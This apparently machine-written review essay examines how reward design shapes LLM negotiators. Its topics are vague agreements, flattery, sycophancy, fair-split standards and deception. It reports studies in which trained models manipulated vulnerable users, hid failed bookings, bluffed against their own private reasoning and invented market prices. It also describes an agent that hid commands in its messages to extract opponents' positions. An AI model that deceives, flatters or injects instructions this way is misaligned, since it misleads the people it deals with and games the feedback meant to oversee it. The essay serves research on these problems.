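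To test whether the statements were just generally appealing, the researchers withheld some people's opinions from the model without telling those people. This group agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale than people whose opinions the model received, but the two groups rated quality similarly. A purely bland statement should have appealed equally to both. The difference is modest, though, and does not show how much of each statement was specific.

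In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the method into the Habermas Machine, which revises its statement after people criticise it. They compared its first statements with those of human mediators, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred one. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, so participants do not seem to have preferred them for being vaguer. The raters saw no difference in how well the statements included the minority view.

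The researchers also placed each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 after the critiques. This is good evidence that the system did not simply ignore minorities. It is weaker evidence about whether the statements were vague, because a statement that both sides have merit, and nothing more, could also fall in the middle of the line.

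*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a similar objection to the approval results. Approval alone does not show whether people endorsed a statement because they reasoned their way to common ground or because the model found a framing that everyone could tolerate.

Blandness may become a bigger problem in larger groups. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of accepting a specific claim, independently of the others. A group of five would accept it unanimously 59% of the time, but a group of 100 almost never would. The Habermas Machine does not require unanimity, which weakens this effect, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that seeking endorsement from large groups could still produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

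Minority views may also get too little weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine gives minorities influence only on average, and proposes a method that would guarantee that influence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and found that every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Those models were summarising opinions, not seeking approval, so the result does not show that rewarding approval causes the problem.

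Some designers take precautions against vague statements. *Agora* (2026) scores quality separately from popularity, because a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may attract wide support while saying little. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) sets a minimum length and asks the model to be very detailed. These safeguards are sensible, but they are not evidence of how often vagueness occurs without them.

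None of these experiments tests whether rewarding only agreement makes a negotiator vague. A direct test could train two copies of a model with that reward. One copy would close its deals through binding fields, and the other through a judge who reads the final text. Two independent readers could then write down the terms of each agreement. If the judged copy had learned to be vague, the readers would disagree more often about its agreements than about the other copy's, or find more terms missing.

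### When it makes sense to leave a term open

Vagueness is sometimes reasonable. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it does not specify what happens in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because settling every possible dispute in advance would cost too much. Diplomats sometimes use deliberately ambiguous wording so that two sides can cooperate now and return to a disagreement when they know more or trust each other more.

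In the running example, suppose discussing who pays for returning a faulty item carries a 10% risk of losing the $40 gain, which costs the two sides $4 on average. If they leave the question open and the item is faulty, the dispute will cost them $50. With a 2% chance of a fault, leaving the question open costs $1 on average and is the better choice. With a 20% chance, it costs $10 on average, and they should settle the question first.

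An agreement can also leave a question open without hiding it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement", even if it does not match their own view. A contract can similarly state that the parties have not agreed on returns and name someone to decide if the issue comes up. Both sides then know what they have left unsettled, which they would not know if the contract promised "fair terms" and each side read that in its own favour.

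An agreement-only reward gives a model no reason to make these distinctions. The training score reflects the risk that discussing returns will end the talks, but not the cost of a dispute after the sale. Avoiding the subject of returns raises the chance of a deal from 90% to 100%, whether faults are rare or common. Researchers could correct this by having the program randomly determine whether the item turns out to be faulty, and subtracting the cost of any dispute from the reward.

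## Flattery, and what happens when the counterpart is the judge

A negotiator can keep a counterpart agreeable by avoiding awkward subjects or by being nice. Niceness can be courtesy, flattery or sycophancy, which are easy to confuse in a transcript.

*Courtesy* is ordinary politeness, such as a buyer writing "Thanks for getting back to me so quickly." *Tactical flattery* is praise or warmth that a speaker uses because it makes the counterpart or a judge more favourable, whether or not the speaker means it, such as "You have a great eye, and I'd rather buy from you than from anyone else." *Sycophancy* is agreeing against one's own judgement. If the seller in the running example says the item is worth $95 and the buyer model has privately estimated $75, a sycophantic buyer writes "You're right, $95 is a fair price."

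Flattery doesn't change the buyer's offer, but sycophancy means giving up an argument the buyer needs to bring the price down. Sycophancy is also easier to detect. A researcher can ask the model for its estimate before the seller speaks, then check whether the estimate moves when the seller disagrees without offering new evidence.

Flattery is harder to identify because the same sentence can be courtesy or flattery, depending on the speaker. With a trained model, researchers can ask whether training made praise more common because praise brought better results, instead of guessing at motives.

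### How a reward can spread praise

The earlier seller accepts a demand for a share *d* of the bargaining range with probability 1 − *d*, so a buyer who offers $80 gets a deal half the time. If a compliment raises the chance of acceptance by five percentage points, the average agreement-only reward at $80 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the average own-surplus reward rises from 0.25 to 0.275. Training on either reward would therefore favor the compliment.

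An own-surplus reward also teaches the buyer to use some of the goodwill to demand more. With flattery, the chance of acceptance is 1.05 − *d*, so the best demand rises from 0.50 to 0.525. The buyer therefore offers $79, slightly less than it would offer a seller it hadn't flattered.

If the compliment has no effect on the seller, an outcome-only reward neither encourages nor discourages it, so the model keeps whatever habit it had before training. Any penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve that habit.

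Training can also make praise more common when the praise has no effect on the outcome. Averaging over many dialogues removes the credit for a useless compliment only if the compliment appears about equally often in good and bad dialogues. Suppose the model always writes "I appreciate the offer, but I can't go above $75" when it holds firm. If holding firm increases the reward, training makes the whole sentence more common, including the first four words. More data won't separate the credit for the thanks from the credit for the refusal, because the model never writes one without the other.

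To test whether the praise affects the counterpart, a researcher could take a message the trained model wrote and remove the praise, leaving the offer and arguments unchanged. The same counterpart would then answer both versions many times from the same point in the conversation. If it accepts the original more often, or settles on better terms, the praise works on that counterpart. If the results are the same, the reward would not have selected for it.

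A version with plain thanks in place of the praise would also be useful, since a counterpart may dislike a curt message without caring about compliments. The test should include both the practice counterpart, to find out what training rewarded, and an unfamiliar one, to find out whether the lesson holds elsewhere.

Detecting a small effect takes many replies. The researcher would need about 1,600 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 55%. Collecting that many is cheap when the counterpart is a model but expensive when it is a person.

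A car sale from Tabacof and Joglekar's tests shows why reading transcripts is not enough to tell whether flattery works. The buyer offered $40,000 for a car with the premium interior. The trained 12B seller began its reply, "I really appreciate you being willing to keep the Premium interior", then said it could accept the price if the deal included an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer eventually agreed to the service plan but not the accessories. The thanks may have helped win the service plan, but so may the seller's willingness to come down from $42,500.

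### More polite, and often firmer

Hua and colleagues counted courteous language and firm language, such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable", in four of their six games. The table shows the percentage of messages to the counterpart that contained each kind.

| Game | Polite: untrained | Polite: imitation | Polite: after RL | Firm: untrained | Firm: imitation | Firm: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
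| CaSiNo | 16% | 10% | 59% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Deal or No Deal | 8% | 15% | 36% | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| Craigslist | 53% | 15% | 51% | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Job Interview | 35% | 12% | 40% | 2% | 7% | 43% |

The imitation figures for the camping and book-and-hat games come from separate runs, while the Craigslist and job models were trained by imitation before reinforcement learning.

For Craigslist, imitation removed most of the politeness and reinforcement learning brought it back, so a comparison of only the first and last stages would suggest that training had left it alone. The reward may have favoured politeness, or reinforcement learning may have undone part of the imitation training, as it seems to have done in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment. But firm language rose from 3% to 23% in the same stage, so reinforcement learning did not simply restore the old model.

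Hua and colleagues describe the result as "polite commitment", meaning clear limits stated in cooperative language. This description fits three of the games, but in the book-and-hat game, politeness rose while firm language ended at its starting level.

The trained models also wrote longer messages to the counterpart, which makes a phrase like "thank you" more likely to appear. Length alone is unlikely to explain the largest increase, from 16% to 59% in the camping game. If courteous phrases appeared at a constant rate per word, messages in that game would have to be about five times as long to produce that increase.

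The counts do not show that politeness improved the results. Politeness rose most in the camping game, which had the smallest gain in score, while the Craigslist score rose far more with almost no net change in politeness. Four games are too few to rule out a benefit, and politeness could help in some games but not others. Hua and colleagues also did not test what happens without the polite phrases, and their count does not separate courtesy from flattery.

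Tabacof and Joglekar's counts are narrower. They recorded how often their smallest seller began a turn with the words "I appreciate".

| Version of the 2.3B seller | Turns that begin "I appreciate" | Deal rate | Average value of a deal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.1% | 93.9% | 0.469 | 0.422 |
| Trained at triple the standard rate | 17.5% | 94.8% | 0.501 | 0.460 |
| Trained at ten times the standard rate | 53.4% | 87.6% | 0.582 | 0.473 |

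The seller trained at triple the rate improved while using the phrase about as often as before, so the phrase was not necessary for improvement. The seller that used it in more than half its turns closed the fewest deals. If the thanks made buyers more willing to agree, that seller's stubbornness more than cancelled the effect.

That seller gained only against the GPT buyer, so "I appreciate" may work on GPT models and not on Claude. But its messages had also deteriorated in other ways, and it left 131 placeholders unfilled, including one for the seller's specialty. Because these habits changed together, the count shows that the messages collapsed into stock phrases, but not which habit, if any, influenced the buyer.

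### Does warmth pay?

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition between agents that nobody trained to negotiate. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and met every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, and a job offer.

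Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sociable and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and competitive. The researchers estimated how each trait related to the results while holding the other constant.

Warm agents reached more deals, both over price alone and over several terms. In the negotiations over several terms, they also earned more points overall and created more joint value. But within the deals they closed, they earned fewer points than colder agents, and their advantage in joint value was no longer statistically significant, so their overall advantage came from reaching deals more often. Dominant agents earned more points from the deals they closed but created less joint value, and they were not significantly more or less likely to reach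 a deal.

If warmth caused these differences, an agreement-only reward would favour it. An own-surplus reward would also favour it in negotiations over several issues, because the additional deals outweighed the weaker terms. The researchers report no such overall gain in negotiations over price alone. A model that combined warmth with firmness might get some of the benefits of each, which may explain the polite commitment in Hua and colleagues' games. The competition showed no sign that the two traits strengthen or weaken each other.

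Warm agents may have earned fewer points per deal because they also closed harder negotiations, not because they gave in. Suppose a cold agent closes six easy negotiations at 60 points each, and a warm agent closes the same six on the same terms plus two difficult ones at 40 points each. The warm agent averages 55 points per deal, compared with the cold agent's 60, but earns 440 points in total, compared with 360.

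A more serious problem is that the ratings measured the warmth of the instructions, and someone who tells an agent to be sympathetic may also tell it to compromise. The agent would then reach more deals on worse terms even if its friendly words had no effect. Warm agents did express gratitude much more often, with a correlation of 0.67, but the study did not test the words separately from the concessions.

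The results also show only how one small model responds to copies of itself. To check for a similar response in people, Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people negotiate with the agents and rate the experience. Their ratings correlated with the agents' ratings at 0.54. This suggests that people and models like some of the same things in a negotiator, but not that people concede more to a negotiator they like.

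In the competition, counterparts also rated each negotiation afterward, and their ratings counted toward an agent's overall score. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever an offer fell short of what they had revealed. Its ratings were in the bottom 4%, which ruined its overall ranking.

The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and kept its plans hidden. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the counterpart's rating, so a good rating did not require a poor deal. But people wrote its instructions, and training a model to raise the rating may produce less admirable methods.

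### Learning from judgments of whole conversations

Most chat models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers (usually single replies), a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the chat model for answers that the second model scores highly.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extended this to whole conversations. They argue that the value of a turn often depends on what follows. A seller's high asking price may look like a mistake when judged alone but make sense as part of a plan to raise the final price.

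Their version of multi-turn RLHF gives each conversation a score *r*, chosen so that the scores predict a judge's preferences:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training then uses *r* as an outcome-only reward.

The researchers also proposed multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), a method that doesn't use a fixed score. The model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one the judge would choose. A critic turns that estimate into credit for individual turns, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Because each conversation is compared with another from the current model, the standard rises as the model improves. In theory, the method ends at a model that no other beats under the judge's preferences,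 once the penalty for drift is included.

They tested both methods on a simulated teacher who explains a topic to a simulated student. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, served as the judge in place of human raters. With teachers of 3 billion parameters, it preferred the multi-turn RLHF teacher to one trained only by imitation in 89.9% of comparisons, and to one trained on judgments of single turns in 82.0%. The best version of MTPO beat the multi-turn RLHF teacher in 86.1% of comparisons.

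Gemini was instructed to look for clear and enthusiastic teaching, and for students who felt comfortable asking questions and disagreeing. A teacher could plausibly please such a judge by praising every question. The experiment shows that one judgment per conversation can shape a model's manner, but it doesn't show whether such a judgment produces flattery, because Shani and colleagues did not measure praise. It also doesn't test what happens when the counterpart is the judge, since the student did not supply the reward.

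In their other test, which does involve bargaining, a simulated dealer tries to sell a car for the highest price. The researchers calculated each preference from the two sale prices using the formula above. A dealer trained directly on price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 when it received calculated preferences during training and 58.6 when it used a preference model trained beforehand. Multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2.

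A dealer can learn to sell for more from comparisons alone, without receiving the price as its reward. But the dealer had no separate approval to win, because the price determined every preference. Flattery could have helped only by making the simulated customer pay more, as under an own-surplus reward. Later research on judging longer conversations includes *MUSIC* (2025), which concerns reward models for conversations of several turns.

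### When the person in the conversation gives the score

When the counterpart assigns the reward, flattery can raise it more directly. The praise no longer has to change the deal, because a pleased counterpart can give a higher score whatever the terms.

Suppose the buyer model's reward is its own share of the bargaining range plus a rating from the seller. The rating is the seller's share, plus 0.1 if the seller enjoyed the conversation. As with a joint-value reward, the two shares add up to 1 at any price in the range, so among completed deals the buyer can learn to raise its reward only by complimenting the seller to earn the extra 0.1. If the rating were the whole reward, the buyer would do best by flattering the seller and paying $100.

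A lower weight on the rating would leave the buyer some reason to bargain, but the buyer would still gain from the compliment. It raises the rating as much as a $4 concession does and costs the buyer nothing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from the simulated users it talked to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, training made the responses that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

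The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, each with only one or two exchanges. None involved bargaining.

| What the user wants | What the simulated feedback favoured | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good short-term experience afterwards | To steer the user towards trying it |
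| Answers on political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |
| Help with a booking that fails | No mention of the failure | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |

The political conversations are the clearest case of sycophancy. The model already agreed with users a good deal before training, and training taught it to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions. In all four settings, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early experiments with a second training method, and they attribute the problem to the feedback.

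The failed booking is the closest analogy to a negotiation, because the user cannot see what the model did and judges only what it says. A buyer likewise rarely knows the seller's cost just after a purchase. One who pays $95 to a charming seller may leave a glowing rating, then learn a week later that others paid $75.

These results depend on how the researchers designed the users. They chose feedback that would reward bad conduct, which they describe as realistic for at least some minorities of users, not for people in general. The experiments therefore show what a model learns if ratings have this flaw, but not how common the flaw is among real people.

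The flaw can have an effect even when it is rare. In the conversations about harmful desires, Williams and colleagues also trained models with groups of users in which as few as 2% could be won over by harmful encouragement. Details in the users' backgrounds suggested which ones were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice.

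A negotiator that learned to flatter in this way would be hard to detect from averages. Suppose praise raises acceptance from 50% to 80% among the 2% of counterparts who respond to it, and the model praises nobody else. Overall acceptance rises by only 0.6 percentage points, and the average rate of praise barely changes. Researchers would have to run the deletion test separately for different kinds of counterpart.

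The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety training into the process improved the models' safety scores but reduced harmful conduct only a little. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. If the same held in bargaining, filtering out obvious compliments could leave a model that flatters more subtly.

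Asking the model why it said something may not help either. Williams and colleagues gave trained models a private space to reason in, which they had not had during training, and the reasoning often justified whatever training had rewarded. If a negotiating model privately claimed that its praise was sincere, that would be weak evidence that the praise was not tactical.

### A case with real users

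In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

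OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.

This account adds real users to the evidence from simulations. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also isn't directly about bargaining, since a ChatGPT user is the person the model is supposed to serve, not a counterpart who wants something at the expense of the model's side. If a buyer's model learned from sellers' ratings, the same pressure to please could cost the buyer money.

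### Bringing sycophancy to the table

A model may also tend to agree before negotiation training begins. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that training models to be agreeable can lead them to concede early or accept the counterpart's view of what is fair, even when that is bad strategy. They offer this as a possible explanation separate from poor reasoning, but did not test it.

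Rewarding a model for its own surplus should discourage sycophancy where it affects the price. A buyer who accepts that $95 is fair will usually pay more than one who disputes it, so training makes the model less likely to accept such claims. A reward only for reaching a deal provides no such correction, and it reinforces sycophancy if sycophancy helps close deals. A reward based on the counterpart's rating may reinforce it even when the deal was already certain.

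A researcher needs the model's private estimate as well as its final price to tell sycophancy from poor reasoning, because both can lead to the same price. A buyer that values an item at $75 but pays $95 because the seller called that fair is being sycophantic. A buyer that pays $95 because it had already miscalculated the item's value as $95 has reasoned poorly, as most of the overpaying buyers did in Liang and Xu's supply-contract game.

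## Fair bargaining: the split and the honesty of the talk

A buyer who avoids flattery can still bargain unfairly by taking nearly all the gain or by lying. *Fair bargaining* therefore means that each side gets a share it could defend to the other, and neither uses deceit to get it.

In the running example, where the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer can pay up to $100, the more even split can come from the less honest talk. Suppose the seller mentions its $60 cost, and the buyer keeps quiet about its own limit, offers $62 and gets the item. Nobody has lied, but the buyer takes 95% of the gain. Now suppose the buyer falsely claims that it can't pay more than $80, the seller falsely claims that it can't take less, and they agree on $80. This splits the gain evenly, so the second sale would count as fairer under a reward that depends only on the price.

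### Three standards for a fair split

Ann and Ben have to divide a book, a hat and a ball. Each values the three items at 10 points in total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Item | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 6 | 4 |
| Hat | 3 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 5 |

The *Nash* standard, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. The *egalitarian* standard picks the deal in which the worse-off side does best. A deal is *envy-free* if neither side would rather have the other's bundle.

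| Ann gets | Ben gets | Points (Ann, Ben) | Product | Lower score | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hat | Ball | 9, 5 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| Book | Hat and ball | 6, 6 | 36 | 6 | Yes |
| Hat | Book and ball | 3, 9 | 27 | 3 | No, Ann would swap |

Only the first division meets the Nash standard, and only the second meets the egalitarian standard. Both are envy-free. The other five possible divisions meet none of the three standards.

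The egalitarian answer also depends on the scale used for each side's points. If Ben's points were doubled, the first division would give 9 and 10 and the second 6 and 12, so the first would become the egalitarian choice. The Nash and envy-free answers would stay the same. Researchers usually put both sides on a scale with the same maximum, which makes the scores look comparable but doesn't show that the two sides care equally about the outcome.

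When the two sides are negotiating only a price and both count their gains in dollars, all three standards recommend an even split, which is a sale at $80 in the running example. The choice of standard matters once there are several things to trade.

### A reward centred on a fair deal

Hua and colleagues built two of these standards into the reward for three of their games. For the book-and-hat and camping games, their program lists every possible division and keeps those that are both efficient and envy-free. The reference deal is the one that gives the trained side the most. For the job game, the reference deal is the egalitarian contract.

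Each side's reference is the best result it could get while still meeting the standard, so it favors that side more than a compromise would. In the example, Ann's reference is 9 points and Ben's is 6, and no division gives both of them that much.

The reward then depends on the trained side's points *z* and its reference *m*, both as fractions of the maximum:

*r* = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] ÷ [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)]

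where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), an S-shaped curve. The formula gives 0 for no points and 1 for all of them. With a reference of 0.6, Ben's rewards are as follows.

| Ben's points | Ann's points | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The reward keeps rising past the reference deal, so Ben earns far more for taking 9 points and leaving Ann 3 than for splitting them evenly, and he earns the most for taking everything. Ann's points enter the formula only through the reference.

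The curve can even make Ben bolder. Suppose he can take the even division for certain or hold out for 9 points and risk getting nothing. If his reward were proportional to his points, holding out would be worthwhile only if it worked more than 67% of the time, but this curve lowers that threshold to 59%.

The reward's design suits the purpose of Hua and colleagues, who wanted to compare results across easy and hard games. A score of 0.6 is strong when the two sides want the same items and weak when they want different ones, and the reference deal corrects for that difference. But the reward doesn't teach fair division, even though its use of a fair reference deal might suggest that it does.

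Under Chawla and colleagues' fair reward, taking more does eventually lower Ben's score, because the reward penalizes unequal points. He would score 6 for the even division, 4.5 for taking 9 points and 2.5 for taking everything.

### Who pays for the trained side's gains

In a negotiation over price alone, whatever one side gains on a sale comes from the other. The training by Liu and colleagues raised the buyer's average share from 24% to 84% and cut the seller's from 76% to 16%.

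Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the same trained buyer captured between 41% and 54% of the range, which is fairly close to even. This seller conceded less. The buyer had the same weights and aim as before, so it hadn't become fairer.

The contracts in Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment leave more room for both sides to gain. The table gives each side's average score, from 0 to 1, for completed deals with the two larger sellers. The buyer's average is the combined score minus the seller's.

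| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Combined | Buyer's loss as a share of seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | Untrained | 0.525 | 0.646 | 1.171 | |
| 12B | Standard | 0.590 | 0.588 | 1.178 | 88% |
| 12B | Triple | 0.602 | 0.604 | 1.206 | 55% |
| 31B | Untrained | 0.542 | 0.655 | 1.197 | |
| 31B | Standard | 0.620 | 0.582 | 1.202 | 93% |
| 31B | Triple | 0.623 | 0.616 | 1.239 | 48% |

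Anywhere from about half to nearly all of the sellers' gains came from the buyers. The buyers had started well ahead because the untrained sellers gave away so much, so when the sellers took some of it back, the gap narrowed. With the 12B seller, the two sides' averages ended almost equal. By the egalitarian standard, that looks like an improvement, even though the buyer lost and nothing in the reward favoured equality.

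However, both sides can have equal averages even when individual deals are unequal. If one side got 0.9 and the other 0.3 in half the contracts, and the reverse in the other half, both would average 0.6. Tabacof and Joglekar did not measure how far each contract was from the Nash deal or whether it was efficient, so their results can't show whether individual contracts became fairer.

The other sellers all trained on the same reward, but it did little to determine how much of their gain came from the buyer. The 4.5B seller at the standard rate gained 0.024 per deal, and the buyer's score didn't change. The 2.3B seller at ten times that rate, which learned to exploit its practice partners, gained 0.105, and the buyer lost the same amount.

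It isn't clear why tripling the rate helped the buyers who bargained with the larger sellers. The 31B seller might have learned to look for exchanges, since at that rate it named the concession it was trading in 54.1% of its closing turns. But the 12B seller did so in only 18.0%, and its combined score rose by nearly as much. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between the rates may not hold in general.

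### Silence, bluffs and invented facts

The buyer in the running example, whose limit is $100, can offer $70 without revealing that limit. This deceives nobody, since each side in a negotiation expects the other to have a limit it hasn't revealed. The buyer can also say "$70 is the most I can pay," which is a *bluff*, a false statement about one's limits, one's interests or the facts, made to get better terms.

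An invented fact, such as "The shop next door sells it for $65," is a bluff about the world outside the negotiation. The seller may reasonably wonder whether $70 is really the buyer's limit, but the shop's price sounds like ordinary information that the seller could also use with other customers.

An agent can mislead without saying anything false. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their agents showed interest in items that were worthless to them and later gave them up as if making a concession. In one game, the agent and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. The agent got all 10 of its possible points and the person got 6.

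Lewis and colleagues call this learned deception and point out that nobody designed it. The agents first imitated dialogues between people who were generally honest, so an agent that only copied them would seldom write a deceptive message, but it could still choose one if it planned ahead for points.

The word "deception" may overstate what the agent is doing. An agent that had learned only to start with a large demand would also ask for everything except the ball. Comparing how often the trained agents and the imitator asked for worthless items would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers give only examples, not rates.

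The deal was fair by all three standards. No other division had a higher product or a better result for the worse-off side, and the person preferred the books and ball to the hats. But the person had misled the agent by saying the ball was worth nothing when it was worth 2 points. A fairness reward based on the final points would not have penalized that false statement.

### The buyer that could "go no higher"

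In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the trained buyer told a clearer falsehood while bargaining for cologne. It had a $56 budget but offered $30 and wrote, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." In its private reasoning for the same turn, it noted that the seller's last price, $35, was within the budget and described $30 as a strong "pressure point", so it had not lost track of its limit.

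The seller was bluffing too. It had told the buyer it couldn't go below $30, and it refused $25 after privately working out that $25 would be profitable. Nobody had trained this seller to negotiate, so bluffing doesn't require a negotiation reward.

The untrained buyer truthfully disclosed its $56 budget, which it could have kept private, and then got the worst possible split.

The trained buyer opened much lower, and the seller had already named $30 as its floor two turns before the bluff, so the seller might have accepted a plain offer of $30. The transcript therefore doesn't establish that lying saved the buyer $26, or that the reward taught it to lie for that reason. The same deletion test as for flattery would show whether the false sentence mattered.

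Part of the buyer's talk also came from its instructions. Its first message offered $10 and said that it was "really tight on budget", much like a sample message in the instructions in which the buyer of a $15 apple offers $10 and says it is "tight on budget". Training may have made this opening more common. Liu and colleagues did not count false statements before and after training, so the size of any change is unknown.

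### Market prices from nowhere

Hua and colleagues counted how often their Craigslist buyer revealed its private target price. The share of messages that did so fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% after imitation training. This change is compatible with honest bargaining, since a buyer can keep its target price private without lying.

Imitation also taught the buyer to cite market prices, such as what similar items sold for elsewhere. These references rose from 3.7% to 29.6% of messages. The game gave the buyer no information about other prices, so the buyer made up some of the ones it cited. Hua and colleagues count this as a limitation of their method.

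The invented prices had already appeared in the imitation stage, so reinforcement learning did not introduce them. The published figures don't show whether it made them more or less common.

Reinforcement learning increased talk of final offers and firm limits, and some of these claims may have been true. A simple check, which needs only the transcripts, would be to count how often the buyer raised its price after calling an offer final.

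Invented facts are harder to check automatically. The program has both sides' limits in advance, but to detect an invented market price it also needs a record of everything the buyer has been told and a way to compare each claim with that record.

### Measuring how far a listener is misled

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. They list the relevant facts, ask a language model what the listener would believe about each one before and after the conversation, and compare those beliefs with the truth. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

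(total error after − total error before) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

Suppose two claims matter in the running example: that the buyer can pay more than $80, which is true, and that a nearby shop sells the item for $65, which is false. The seller initially thinks each claim is 50% likely to be true and mostly believes what the buyer says. The table shows the effect of a single message.

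| Buyer's message | Seller's belief that the buyer can pay over $80 | Seller's belief in the $65 price | Total error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | |
| "I'd like to pay $70." | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| "$70 is the most I can pay." | 10% | 50% | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| "The shop next door sells it for $65." | 50% | 90% | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| "I can go up to $100." | 90% | 50% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

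The measure treats the bluff about the limit and the invented price alike. A researcher who considers the bluff acceptable would have to leave the buyer's limit off the list of facts.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four kinds of conversation: a seller inviting a buyer to see a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and the game of books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.672 for a count of the messages that a judge model labeled deceptive.

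By that simpler count, about 26% of messages were deceptive overall. The bargaining game was the most deceptive of the four tasks by this count, at 39.5%, but the least deceptive by average belief misalignment, at 0.362 (rescaled to 0–1). False statements may have changed the listener's beliefs less in that game.

Telling a model to maximise its own score also reduced belief misalignment in the bargaining game. This is evidence that pursuing one's own gain doesn't always produce deceit, although instructing a model is not the same as training it on a reward.

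The researchers then tried to train deception away, using only the house showings. They started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and used about 9,700 dialogue pairs for training and 2,400 for testing. The main version used PPO and rewarded low belief misalignment, calculated at the end of the conversation. This reward is still outcome-only in form, but it is based on what the listener ends up believing.

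| Version of the 8B model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO version scored 77.6% lower on misalignment than the instruction-tuned model and about 74% lower than the original model, which was its actual starting point. Instructing models to be truthful was less dependable. With those instructions, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 0.48 to 0.33, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model worsened from 0.67 to 0.75.

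Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as not significant, but a fall from 0.53 to 0.40 is about a quarter. The loss shouldn't all be attributed to honesty, since the version trained only for task reward, with a different method, also fell to 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues removed a good part of the deception with almost no loss in task performance.

The 0.11 warrants caution for two reasons. The evaluation used the same measure that the model was trained to satisfy, and the human ratings supporting that measure came from dialogues with other models. The simulated listener was also designed to assume that most statements were true. A suspicious listener would believe fewer lies and might also disbelieve honest statements.

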